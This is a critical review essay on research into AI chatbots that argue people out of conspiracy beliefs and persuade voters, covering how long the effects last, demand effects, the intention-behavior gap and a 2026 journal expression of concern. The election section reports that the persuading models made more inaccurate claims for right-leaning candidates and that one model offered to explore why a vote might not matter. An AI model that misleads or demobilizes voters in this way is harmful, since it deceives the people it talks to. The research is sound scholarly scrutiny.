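# Do AI debunking effects last and change behavior? The claims of Costello, Pennycook and Rand

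## The 2024 experiment and its two-month follow-up

Debunking means trying to correct a false belief that someone already holds. It has mostly gone poorly with conspiracy theories, which explain events as the secret work of powerful plotters. Many psychologists had concluded that people believe these theories for emotional or social reasons that evidence cannot change. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, published by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in *Science* in September 2024, reported two experiments that suggested otherwise. Believers argued for a few minutes with OpenAI's language model GPT-4 Turbo, and their belief fell by about 20% on average. The chatbot is now known as DebunkBot, and the group also runs it as a public website.

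Two claims have accompanied that result. The first is that the effect lasts, since the drop in belief was still there two months later. The second is that it extends to behavior, since participants also changed their answers about what they would do. Four kinds of measurement bear on these claims, and they are easy to confuse. A belief rating records how true a person thinks a statement is. A behavioral intention is a person's unverified prediction of what they would do. Vote preferences cover ratings of candidates and statements about whom one would vote for today. A recorded action is something researchers observe, such as signing a real petition or giving money. The 2024 experiments showed lasting effects only on belief, so the first claim depends on belief ratings.

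### From free text to a number

Costello and colleagues recruited US adults from a paid online panel. Each participant described, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo condensed these answers into one sentence, the focal belief. Participants then rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded from the analysis anyone who did not describe a conspiracy theory, rated the sentence below 50, or said it was an inaccurate summary.

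This open-ended start is the main difference from older debunking studies. Two people who think the moon landing was faked may rely on quite different evidence, and a standard rebuttal will miss much of it. In this experiment, the software inserted each person's theory, reasons and rating into the model's instructions, along with an order to "very effectively persuade" them to drop the belief. Participants, who knew they were talking to an AI, then had a three-round conversation with the model that lasted 8.4 minutes on average. The model's replies often ran to hundreds of words. At the end, participants rated the same sentence again.

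A random 60% of participants had that conversation. The other 40% had a control conversation of similar form about the American medical system, their experiences with firefighters, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The study needed a control group because participants had to rate a belief at 50 or more to be eligible, and some of them will have given an unusually high rating that day. Their second rating would tend to drop even if nobody had argued with them, which is called regression to the mean. Control participants should show the same drop, so the difference between the groups isolates the effect of the debunking conversation.

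In the original analysis of Study 1, which ran in January 2024, that difference was 16.8 scale points, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) of 13.8 to 19.7. Study 2, which ran in February and March, used slightly softer wording and blocked participants from pasting text, to stop them from using their own chatbots. Its treatment effect was 12.3 points.

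The familiar "20%" is the average drop in belief as a fraction of the starting rating, not the share of believers who changed sides. In Study 1, average belief fell by 21.4% in the treatment group and by 1.0% in the control group. After the conversation, 27.4% of treated participants no longer leaned towards the theory, rating it below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of controls. That is a lot for an eight-minute chat, though nearly three quarters of treated participants still rated the theory at 50 or above. People who called the theory extremely important to their worldview moved less, by 5.8 points, with a confidence interval that only just excludes zero.

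### Ten days and two months later

Costello and colleagues recontacted only the Study 1 participants, after 10 days and again after two months. At two months, 529 people rated their focal belief again. Treated participants' ratings had changed by an estimated 0.03 points since just after the chat, with an interval from −2.24 to 2.31. At 10 days, the estimated change was 0.63 points in size (its printed sign does not fit its interval). Neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

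The estimated rebound is near zero, and the interval around it is narrow. The largest rebound within that interval is about 2.3 points, or a seventh of the immediate 16.8-point effect. The data therefore count against the usual expectation that much of a persuasive message's effect fades within weeks. A small decay is still possible, and the data cover only the participants who returned for the follow-up.

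The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many participants missed the two-month follow-up. To test the result, Costello, Pennycook and Rand assumed that the 14% who missed it had returned to their original belief, and still found an effect of 12.7 points. But their methods section gives dropout of about 16% at 10 days and 31 to 32% at two months, so the 14% cannot describe the later survey. By a rough calculation, if 68% of people kept the full 16.8-point effect and everyone else reverted entirely, most of the effect would remain, at about 11 points on average. Assuming complete reversion is harsh, because those who left had started with much the same level of belief as those who stayed.

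The conversation also reduced belief in conspiracy theories that participants had not discussed. Study 1 participants rated 15 well-known conspiracy theories before the chat, after it and at both recontacts. When theories matching a participant's focal belief are excluded, average belief in the treatment group fell by 3.05 points immediately and was still 2.46 points below its starting level at two months. The average change is small because many participants had never believed most of the 15. Among the theories a person did believe at the outset, ratings fell by 9.4 points after debunking and by 3.3 points after a control conversation. At two months, the gap between the groups was 5.3 points. These figures are also the original estimates.

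### Later recontacts

The closest thing to a second test of durability is an experiment on a harder subject. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 US adults who endorsed at least one such theory, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to argue against it. Belief fell by 13.1 points more than in a control conversation. After 35 to 44 days, 896 people returned, and the researchers report that 49% of the original effect remained.

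Much of the apparent contradiction with the 2024 result comes from how the 49% was calculated. It is a regression coefficient. The method comes from the election experiments, in one of which the effect had also partly faded after a month. The regression used each person's change from the first rating to the one just after the chat to predict their change from the first rating to the recontact. A coefficient of 1 would mean no decay, and 0 would mean total decay. The calculation includes changes from any cause, in every group, so someone who misplaced the slider after the chat and rated accurately at the recontact would look like a persuaded person relapsing.

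The debunking group's raw averages suggest a more lasting effect. Mean belief fell from 82.3 before the chat to 67.4 just after it, then rose to 70.3 at recontact, so about 80% of the drop remained. Rabb and colleagues attribute most of the gap between this 80% and the 49% figure to the control group, whose belief also fell over the month. The 2024 finding of no detectable decay, like the 80% figure, is based on changes within the treated group. Treated participants' belief rebounded by 0.03 points over two months in 2024 and by 2.9 points over about five weeks in Rabb and colleagues' study. In both studies the change in belief well outlasted the conversation, but the 2024 paper's phrase "virtually undiminished" seems to describe the favorable end of the range.

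The group also recontacted participants from two experiments on breaking news, but did not ask again about the belief they had discussed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports the first experiment, which was run in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Of 789 participants, 472 held a conspiratorial view of the event, and debunking lowered their belief in it by about 7 points relative to a control conversation. Two months later, after a gunman was charged with a second attempt, the researchers surveyed 270 of these believers about the new incident. Treated participants had about half the odds of the others of thinking that only a powerful few would ever learn the truth.

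A larger experiment after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 found weaker evidence that the effect carries over to other conspiracy beliefs. Costello and colleagues again found an immediate effect of about 7 points, but a month later treated participants were no less conspiratorial about a church shooting in Michigan. Their belief in a set of general conspiracy claims was 3.3 points lower, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and lost statistical significance after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up. The researchers call the carry-over "suggestive", which seems right. Neither follow-up can show whether the original belief stayed lower.

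### Do participants give the answer the study wants?

All of these results depend on participants rating their own belief on a slider, and they could easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. Someone who has just read several screens of argument against a theory and is asked to rate it again may lower the rating out of politeness or to look reasonable. Psychologists call this a demand effect. If it explained the findings, they would be weak evidence of a change in belief and even weaker evidence of a change in behavior.

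The two-month result is the usual reply to the objection that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Costello and colleagues think it implausible that participants would remember what the researchers wanted after a month or two, and they cite earlier tests that found little such compliance in anonymous online studies. The result does rule out momentary politeness. It is weaker evidence against a wish to be consistent, because the two-month survey asked the same people about the same statement, and some may have remembered which way their answers had changed.

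A second reply in the 2024 paper concerns theories that are true. In Study 2, roughly 20 participants (1.2% of the sample) named real conspiracies such as MK Ultra, the CIA's program of mind-control experiments. If people were just lowering their ratings on cue, they should have done so here too, but the estimated effect was an increase of 6.5 points. That estimate is very imprecise, with an interval from −39 to +52 that includes both large decreases and large increases. The contrast with all other theories was statistically significant, but it depends on the same small group. The argument also has a logical gap, because if the model conceded that MK Ultra had happened, a participant who wanted to please it had no reason to lower the rating.

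Rabb and colleagues later tested more directly whether participants were reporting what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. They showed one group a notice that their belief had been identified as a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no counterarguments. The notice made the approved answer plain, yet the debunking dialogue reduced belief by 9.3 points more. By subtraction, the notice alone reduced belief by about 4 points. They conclude that demand effects cannot explain the dialogue's effect. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a line of text exerts less social pressure than a conversation.

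*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) closed most of that gap by keeping the conversation and removing the evidence. In one condition, the model still told participants that their theory was false and tried to change their minds, but it could not use facts or reasoned argument, so it relied on stories and emotional appeals. Belief dropped by 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in the standard version, although participants eager to comply had much the same cue in both conditions. In another condition, the researchers told participants beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, which should have made compliance easier. Belief fell by 9.1 points, no more than usual. That comparison could not reliably detect differences smaller than six or seven points, so a small demand effect might have gone undetected.

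Together, the experiments suggest that compliance could explain a few points of the effect but is unlikely to explain 12 or 16. People may still feel obliged to concede to a good argument and not to a bad one. On a rating scale, this is nearly impossible to distinguish from persuasion, which is one reason to want evidence of what people do afterwards.

### The 2026 correction

In June 2026, Science raised a separate doubt about the data by issuing an expression of concern, the notice a journal uses to warn readers while it looks into a problem. Phelan reports in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a release from the journal's publisher, that the screening criteria in the paper did not match those in the analysis code, and that an error in merging code had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. Outsiders therefore had trouble reproducing some of the published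 values. The authors had sent Science a corrected analysis and said that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Science was still evaluating it.

The original manuscript's abstract gives the number of believers as 2,190, but the samples in its methods section add up to 2,327. It is unclear whether this mismatch and the odd 14% dropout figure have the same cause.

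Costello told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that none of the findings or conclusions would change. In the same article, Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. This is encouraging evidence for the immediate effect, but the article gives no sample sizes or estimates and doesn't mention any later follow-up with participants that would show whether the effect lasts.

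Costello, Pennycook and Rand replaced the public files on September 29, 2026. *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) now lists screened samples of 748 people in Study 1 and 1,346 in Study 2, of whom 2,044 gave belief ratings both before and after the conversation. The new description repeats the claims of a 20% reduction and an effect at two months, but it gives no corrected estimates in scale points. It is unconfirmed whether Science has published the correction itself. The 16.8 and 12.3 points, the two-month change of 0.03 and the spillover results should be read as original figures until corrected estimates are available.

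The revision looks less threatening to the follow-up than to the rest of the paper. The manuscript reports 774 participants in Study 1, so that sample shrank by a net 26 people, while Study 2 lost about 200. The immediate effect no longer depends on the disputed files, because Costello and colleagues tested it in a new sample of 903 people, using the newer model GPT-5.2. They found that a debunking dialogue lowered belief by about 13 points more than a control conversation. They did not report recontacting that sample, so the two-month claim rests on the 529 people who answered in 2024.

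## Stated intentions to act and to share

Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked participants in Study 2, not those 529 people, what they would do. They never recontacted the Study 2 participants, so nothing in the paper shows that changed intentions last. It is easy to conflate the lasting drop in belief with the shift in intentions, and Costello and colleagues come close to doing so when they cite the durability of their findings "along with" the shift in intentions as signs that participants had absorbed the arguments.

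### The questions in the 2024 study

In both waves of Study 2 (2a and 2b), the researchers asked participants how they would respond to social media accounts that promote their focal belief. On the three-point answer scale, higher scores meant ignoring or unfollowing the accounts. A question about people who believe the theory used a five-point scale, on which higher scores meant more willingness to ignore them or argue against them.

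In wave 2a, the question about protests did not specify whether the protest was for or against the theory, which made the answers impossible to interpret. For wave 2b, the researchers described people the participant knew joining "a protest or action in support of the theory you described" and asked "how likely would you be to join in?" They also dropped a question about collective action against the theory, because its answer scale did not match the direction of its wording.

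Because the scales differ in length, Costello and colleagues report standardized coefficients (β). Each β is the difference between the debunking and control groups in standard deviations, which measure how widely answers vary from person to person. For ignoring or unfollowing accounts, β was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.50). If the standard deviation on that three-point scale was 0.7 (an assumed figure), the groups differed by about 0.27 of a step, as if roughly one person in four had moved up a step and the rest had not changed.

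For ignoring or arguing with believers, β was 0.42 (0.31 to 0.54). Belief itself moved by 0.79 standard deviations in Study 2, so these intentions moved about half as far, though the comparison is rough because the scales are very different. For joining a protest, β was −0.12 (−0.27 to 0.03), which points towards less protest but is not statistically significant. Few people wanted to protest in the first place, which left little room for a decrease in the only one of the three acts that takes much effort.

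The two positive results also have problems. One question combined ignoring a believer with arguing with one, which are very different actions, so we cannot tell from a higher score which a participant had in mind. The researchers also asked about intentions only after the conversation. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups fair, but demand effects are as much a concern here as for belief ratings.

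According to the September 2026 data release by Costello and colleagues, the corrected analysis uses only wave 2b for protest. They had already excluded the 2a question in the original methods section, so it is unclear whether the published −0.12 was calculated without it. The description of the new files does not include a replacement coefficient. All three β values are the originally published figures.

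### Climate and vaccine conversations

A later experiment from the same research group included a follow-up with participants. In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied 1,947 people who had some reservation about climate change. The most common reservation was that climate change has natural causes (15%), followed by feeling overwhelmed by the problem (10%). One group discussed their reservation with a language model that tried to resolve it. The other two groups had a control conversation, and one of them then read about the scientific consensus.

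The dialogue weakened people's reservations, which the consensus message did not do, and it did more to raise their willingness to make sacrifices for the climate. About 35 to 40% of the dialogue's effect remained a month later, far less than the 2024 study found for belief. Czarnek and colleagues give that range for the effect as a whole, so the willingness to make sacrifices may have faded faster or slower. This willingness is also a loose sort of intention, since it doesn't commit anyone to a particular act by a particular date.

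Independent teams have had mixed results on climate. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) compared a personalized climate chatbot with a web search, a general-purpose chatbot and no intervention. Only the personalized chatbot increased people's intentions to adopt high-impact behaviors, although people learned no more about the impact of climate actions from it than from a web search. A University of Queensland team found that ChatGPT's effects on climate skeptics were small and inconsistent and tended to fade, according to Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*.

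Vaccination suits this purpose better because parents eventually either have their child vaccinated or don't. In *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) studied 930 parents in the US, Canada and the UK whose children had not been vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), the main cause of cervical cancer. Parents rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child within 12 months on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 28.

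At least a week later, the researchers randomly assigned the parents to one of four groups. One group received no message. Another spent at least three minutes reading about 600 words of official health material. The other two talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for at least three minutes, with the model replying in its default style to one group and in short, chatty messages to the other. The model had been given each parent's main reason for hesitating. The delay after the first rating was a precaution against demand effects, since parents would find it harder to adjust their second answer to fit one they had given at least a week earlier.

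Compared with no message, the chatty version of the chatbot raised intentions by 7.1 points, the default version by 10.3, and the health material by about 12. The difference between the health material and the chatty version was statistically significant. After 45 days, the health material still had an effect of 7.4 points, while neither chatbot had a detectable one.

The published version of the trial, *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2026), includes 1,297 randomized parents and reports the same result at 45 days. The preprint found no chatbot effect by day 15, but in the published version, according to ReachMD's *LLM Chatbot Conversations and Parental HPV Vaccine Intentions in a Trial* (2026), the chatty chatbot still did better than no message. In both versions, no group reported more vaccinations than the parents who received no message. The preprint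 also found no increase in donations to an immunization charity or in clicks on an appointment-booking link.

*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent*, a trial of 7,368 Americans recruited in October 2025, also found little difference between a chatbot and a brochure. GPT-4 Turbo raised the intention to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points and daughters by 7.7, relative to a control conversation. A brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) raised them by 8.0 and 5.5, and neither difference from the chatbot was statistically significant. In an earlier preprint by Xu and colleagues, a chatbot did about 4 points better than a CDC brochure. But as Sehgal and colleagues point out, parents in that study had to spend only one minute on the brochure, while they talked to the chatbot for an average of twelve minutes.

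Some participants in the large trial did not have children yet, so they were predicting a decision many years away. In an unplanned analysis, the chatbot was more likely than the brochure to produce increases of more than 30 points. If that result holds up, the two could affect behavior differently even if their averages are equal, because someone who goes from 20 to 28 will probably still not book an appointment, while someone who goes from 40 to 75 might.

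### Willingness to share

Much of the concern about conspiracy theories is that people pass them on. In 2024, Costello and colleagues did not ask whether participants would post or forward the theory they had discussed, and they did not track any accounts. The question about unfollowing comes closest, but it is about what a person reads, and someone might stop following an account and still repeat its claims to friends. The climate and vaccine results above concern attitudes, intentions and vaccination, not sharing.

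Pennycook and Rand have a general argument for taking survey answers about sharing seriously. In 2020, Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand compared people's stated willingness to share political news headlines with how often Twitter users had actually shared those stories. The headlines that survey participants were more willing to share also tended to get more shares on Twitter, which is evidence that the survey answers are not just noise.

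An intervention could change people's answers about sharing without changing what they share. The correlation between survey answers and Twitter sharing is across headlines, and it reflects that some stories appeal to people more than others in both settings. Suppose a debunking conversation made everyone report 20 points less willingness to share every headline, purely out of politeness, but had no influence on what they posted. The headlines would keep the same ranking, and the correlation with Twitter would stay the same. A researcher who looked only at the survey would wrongly conclude that the conversation had greatly reduced sharing. To measure the effect on sharing, someone would have to randomly assign people to a debunking or control conversation and then count what they post.

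### How much of a changed intention reaches behavior

Psychologists have found the same problem with intentions in general. Across many behaviors, people's intentions and actions have an average correlation of about 0.53. But *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a review of this research, cautions that a good predictor of behavior in correlational studies may not change behavior much when researchers manipulate it. For example, people who already intend to exercise may also have more free time or live closer to a gym than people who don't.

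In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) collected 47 experimental tests in which researchers randomly assigned some people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions, then compared the groups' later behavior. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior changed by 0.36, about 55% as much.

By that ratio, the 2024 result of a 0.39 standard deviation change in intention to unfollow would correspond to a change of about 0.21 standard deviations in behavior. Suppose that 30% of the control group would really unfollow a conspiracy account, and that people's underlying readiness to do so follows a bell curve. If the whole change in intention carried over to behavior, about 45% of the debunking group would unfollow, a gain of 15 percentage points. With the usual shrinkage, about 38% would, a gain of eight points.

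This is only an illustration, and 55% could be the wrong number for AI debunking. It is a ratio of two averages from studies of other treatments and behaviors. Those treatments may have changed behavior in ways unrelated to intention, such as by teaching a skill, and a chatbot that only argues has fewer ways to do that. Some of the 0.39 may also be a demand effect, which would produce no change in behavior. On the other hand, unfollowing an account takes a couple of taps, so people might carry out that intention more reliably than a plan to exercise three times a week. People who intend to argue with believers can do so only if they meet some.

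Sehgal and colleagues' trial measured both intentions and reported vaccinations, but it was too small to test the ratio. In the published version, the default chatbot initially raised intentions by 0.48 standard deviations, which would predict a change in behavior of about 0.26. If 5% of parents in the no-message group had their child vaccinated within 45 days (again an assumed figure), the prediction for the chatbot group would be about 8%. The preprint has only about 170 parents per group at the last follow-up, so a difference of three percentage points would be very hard to detect. The lack of extra vaccinations is weak evidence that the rise in intentions did not affect behavior. The disappearance of the chatbots' effect on intentions is better evidence, because parents who no longer have stronger intentions than others have little reason to vaccinate more.

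Behavior can also change when intentions do not. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) followed 2,671 parents of girls in 180 middle school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province, China. They randomly gave half of the classes two weeks' access to a vaccine chatbot, while the other half had only the usual local health promotion. At the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had booked or obtained the HPV vaccine for their daughter, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of these parents had only booked, and just 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the other had been vaccinated. Yet the share of parents willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74.3% to 70.9% with the chatbot and from 72.1% to 68.1% without it, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

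Before the trial, nearly three quarters of these parents were already willing, but hardly any had acted. They asked the chatbot most often about safety, but also about eligibility, cost and where to get an appointment. Hou and colleagues found that 49.1% of the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, against 17.6% of the others. The chatbot seems to have helped willing parents with the practical steps, which a survey question about willingness would not measure. DebunkBot differs because it argues against a belief and gives people no appointment to make.

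## Vote preferences in the election experiments

Voting is a natural place to look for effects on behavior because an election gives people a set date on which to act. Costello, Pennycook and Rand worked with Lin, Czarnek and colleagues on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which *Nature* published in December 2025. AI models argued for candidates in three national elections and for either side of a state ballot measure. The researchers then asked participants which candidate they preferred, how likely they were to vote and whom they would vote for, but did not check whether anyone voted.

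### An advocate for either side

The US presidential experiment ran from August 22 to September 5, 2024, with 2,306 participants from two paid online panels. They placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump), chose the policy issue or personal trait that mattered most to their vote, and wrote about it. An AI model that could search the web received their answers. The researchers randomly assigned it to argue for Harris or Trump over three rounds of messages.

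DebunkBot always argues against something its user believes, and that belief is nearly always false. The election experiments had no correct answer, and for about half of the participants, the model argued for the candidate they already favored. Lin and colleagues told the models to be fact-based, and most of the claims were accurate. But in all three countries, the models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the right-leaning candidate. An AI fact-checker gave a score of 20 out of 100 to a passage in one pro-Trump reply that defended school vouchers with a story about a named mother in Las Vegas.

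In the US experiment, Lin and colleagues told participants beforehand that the AI was "neutral and non-judgemental" and that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact. They disclosed the model's real instructions in a debriefing. Nature Asia (2025) nevertheless reports that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. Participants could probably guess the aim after three rounds of praise for one candidate, but a campaign that labeled its chatbot honestly might meet more resistance.

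The ballot measure experiment involved 501 people and focused on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs. In 2025, the team repeated the candidate experiment with 1,530 Canadians choosing between Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and 2,118 Poles choosing between Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki.

### Preference, likelihood of voting and stated vote

None of the experiments about candidates had a neutral control conversation, so the effects in the table are differences between people who talked with AIs advocating for opposing candidates. The Canadian and Polish figures are for the standard version of the AI.

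| Outcome | US | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate preference (scale points) | 2.88 | 10.05 | 9.94 |
| Likelihood of voting among Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski supporters (scale points) | 2.13 | 0.45 (not significant) | 4.40 |
| Likelihood of voting among Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki supporters (scale points) | 2.21 | 1.55 (not significant) | −2.04 (not significant) |
| Stated vote for Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski (percentage points) | 3.06 | 8.43 | 9.48 |
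| Stated vote for Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki (percentage points) | 2.22 | 9.81 | 6.25 |

The 10-point gap in Canada is the sum of two shifts. The pro-Carney AI moved people 4.6 points towards Carney, and the pro-Poilievre AI moved people 5.2 points towards Poilievre. In the article's peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the researchers describe the Canadian and Polish effects as similar in magnitude to those of conspiracy debunking. That comparison is generous, because the 12 to 17 points in the 2024 study came from one AI arguing in one direction, relative to a neutral chat. But everyone in the debunking study started out disagreeing with the AI, while many of the voters already agreed with it and had little room to move.

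Lin and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller in the US because Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and the race had only two serious candidates. They add that the US version of the AI was also told to make its opponents less likely to vote, which may have muddled its message. Facts mattered here, as they had in debunking. When the researchers told the model not to use facts or evidence, the gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland.

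A shift in candidate preference may not change a vote, since a person who goes from 100 to 98 on the preference scale still supports Trump. The researchers therefore also asked whom participants would vote for if the election were held that day, with options for third parties and for not voting. After talking to the pro-Harris AI, 2.1 percentage points more people chose Harris than before, a net change of about 25 people out of 1,174. The pro-Trump AI raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. In Poland, the effects were larger (11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki) when the question was about a runoff between the two, perhaps because supporters of minor candidates could no longer choose their own candidate. The researchers had not preregistered the analysis of stated vote choice, but the effect appeared in all three countries.

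The results for likelihood of voting are much less consistent. In the US, each AI made its own candidate's supporters a little more likely to say they would vote. Neither made the other candidate's supporters less likely to say so, although in one reply the pro-Trump AI offered to explore why "your vote might not significantly impact the outcome". Harris supporters who talked to the pro-Trump AI rated their likelihood of voting 0.4 points higher afterwards, but the change was not statistically significant.

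In Canada, the conversations had no significant effect on how likely either candidate's supporters said they were to vote. Supporters who started below the median rose by about 5.5 points after talking to the AI advocating for their candidate. But this is a before-and-after change in people selected for their low first rating, so some of it is probably regression to the mean. Lin and colleagues explain the drop among Polish participants who started at 100 the same way. In Poland, only Trzaskowski's supporters became more likely to vote, and the effect disappeared when the AI did not personalize its messages or had no detailed instructions on how to persuade. Most participants in all three countries had put their likelihood of voting at or near 100 before the conversation, which left little room for an increase.

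The ballot measure on psychedelics produced the largest shifts. Among people with moderate views, support was 22.7 points higher after talking to an AI that favored legalization than after talking to one that opposed it. Strong opponents moved 14.8 points towards legalization compared with a control conversation, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. The groups were small (only 99 people were strong opponents), but the shifts were much larger than in the presidential race. Most people have thought less about psychedelics policy than about Trump, and they can't use a party label to decide which side to take.

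### How the researchers arrived at "a third"

Lin and colleagues report recontacting participants only in the US presidential experiment. In that experiment, 1,936 participants (84%) answered the questions again between October 4 and November 2, 2024, on average 41 days after the conversation. The researchers concluded that slightly more than a third of the effect remained.

The calculation, which Rabb and colleagues borrowed, starts with three ratings from each person: one before the chat (t0), one just after it (t1) and one at recontact (t2). The immediate change is t1 − t0, and the change at recontact is t2 − t0. The researchers then fitted this equation to everyone who returned:

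t2 − t0 = a + b(t1 − t0) + c·t0

The slope b estimates persistence, where 1 means no decay and 0 means total decay. For candidate preference, b was 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.23 to 0.44.

Suppose two people start at 60, leaning slightly towards Trump. One moves 3 points towards Harris during the conversation, to 57, and the other stays at 60. With a slope of 0.34, the expected difference at recontact is 0.34 × 3, or about one point. If nothing else has changed their minds, the first person will be at about 59 and the second still at 60.

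The equation doesn't include which AI each person talked to, so the estimate makes no use of random assignment. The ratings of the two people in the example would count in the same way whether both had talked to the pro-Harris AI or the one who moved had talked to the pro-Trump AI.

Lin and colleagues directly compared the recontact ratings of people who had talked with the pro-Harris AI and people who had talked with the pro-Trump AI. The gap in candidate preference was roughly 0.75 of a point, or 26% of the original gap, and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The remaining effects on likelihood of voting (42% of the original for Harris supporters and 36% for Trump supporters) were not significant either.

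The share of people saying they would vote for Harris was still 2.97 percentage points higher in the pro-Harris group (interval 0.44 to 5.50), close to the original 3.06. For Trump, the difference was 0.04 points (−2.55 to 2.64). The slope, however, was lower for Harris votes (0.50) than for Trump votes (0.63). The intervals are wide enough to be consistent with both sets of figures, and the one for Trump includes both complete decay and no decay. The Harris result is also fragile because it is exactly at the researchers' threshold for significance after they correct for the number of tests.

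The researchers defend the slope on the grounds that it has more statistical power than a direct comparison. An effect that starts at 3 points and shrinks to 1 is hard to detect in 1,936 people, so a non-significant comparison is weak evidence that nothing lasted. They simulated experiments with a known rate of persistence, using 400 combinations of sample size, effect size and other settings. The slope matched the true rate on average and was significant in 339 of the 400 combinations, while the direct comparison was significant in only 163.

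This is a good reason not to read the direct comparison as proof of complete decay. It is a weaker argument for using the slope, because the simulations assume much of what is in doubt. In the simulated data, only the AI changes a person's rating between the start and end of the chat. Real participants also misplace sliders and reconsider while writing about their most important issue. Some may already have been moving towards a candidate and would have reached the same rating without the AI, but the slope still includes their movement as a lasting effect.

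Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis is correlational, but they think confounding is very unlikely because only about eight minutes separated the first two ratings. The short gap rules out most outside events, but not careless answers. Someone who misplaced the slider before the chat and answered accurately both times afterwards would look like someone the AI had permanently persuaded. Errors in the rating just after the chat instead make persistence look too low, as they could in Rabb and colleagues' study.

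The researchers included the first rating (t0) in the equation to guard against such artifacts, and they describe the results without it as "virtually identical". But for likelihood of voting among Harris supporters, leaving it out raises the slope from 0.39 to 0.55. For candidate preference, the supplement lists a slope of 0.72 without the first rating, but the same number and interval appear in a different analysis just above it, so the 0.72 is probably a copying error.

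The slope and the direct comparison both give a remaining effect of roughly a point or less on a 100-point scale. We can be fairly confident that most of the effect on candidate preference had gone by October, but much less confident that any of it remained.

### Why conspiracy beliefs held up better

The 2024 debunking study found no detectable decay after two months. Part of the contrast with the election experiment comes from the calculation, because Costello and colleagues reported the average change within the treated group, not a slope. In Rabb and colleagues' data, the first method gave 80% persistence and the second gave 49%. But the direct comparison in the election experiment also points to heavy decay, so the method can't explain the whole difference.

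The presidential campaign is an obvious possible reason the effect faded. Participants were exposed to advertising and news about both candidates in the weeks between the two surveys, whereas few people in the debunking study probably met anyone trying to restore their belief in a conspiracy theory. If campaign messages had weakened the effect, it should have faded more in people who followed the election closely. Lin and colleagues found no clear evidence of this, but their test was weak because it relied on people's own reports of how much attention they had paid.

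A second study suggests that AI's effects on political attitudes fade even without a presidential race. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, including Rand, tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 and 11.8 points compared with a control group. In one of the study's experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

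Hackenburg and colleagues define every persuasive effect as a difference between randomized groups, so their figure is probably a more reliable estimate of persistence than the 0.34 slope. It is also close to the 35 to 40% that Czarnek and colleagues found for climate attitudes. Most of the 707 issues must have had far less coverage than Harris and Trump, so campaign coverage is a less plausible explanation for the decay.

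The kind of judgment people were making may matter more. A conspiracy theory is a claim about what happened, and a person who learns that a key piece of evidence has an ordinary explanation can keep believing that explanation after forgetting the conversation. A candidate rating combines many considerations, and the AI discussed only one issue or trait. That issue or trait may count for more than usual for an hour and then return to its normal weight. This is plausible, but testing it would require an experiment that measured both kinds of judgment in the same people and calculated persistence the same way for each.

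The debriefing may also have contributed. Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI had been instructed to persuade them and that its messages were not impartial advice, and referred them to fact-checkers and official election websites. If participants heard this at the end of the first session, the warning, which a real campaign would have no reason to give, could have undone some of the effect.

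### Commentators and a referee on real elections

Two commentaries accompanied the papers. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), Vargiu and Nai, political communication researchers who had also refereed the *Nature* article, treat the persistence result as an answer to critics who expect such shifts to be volatile and inconsequential. That interpretation relies heavily on the slope. Vargiu and Nai are more cautious about real elections, where people can choose whether to talk to a chatbot and many other messages compete for their attention.

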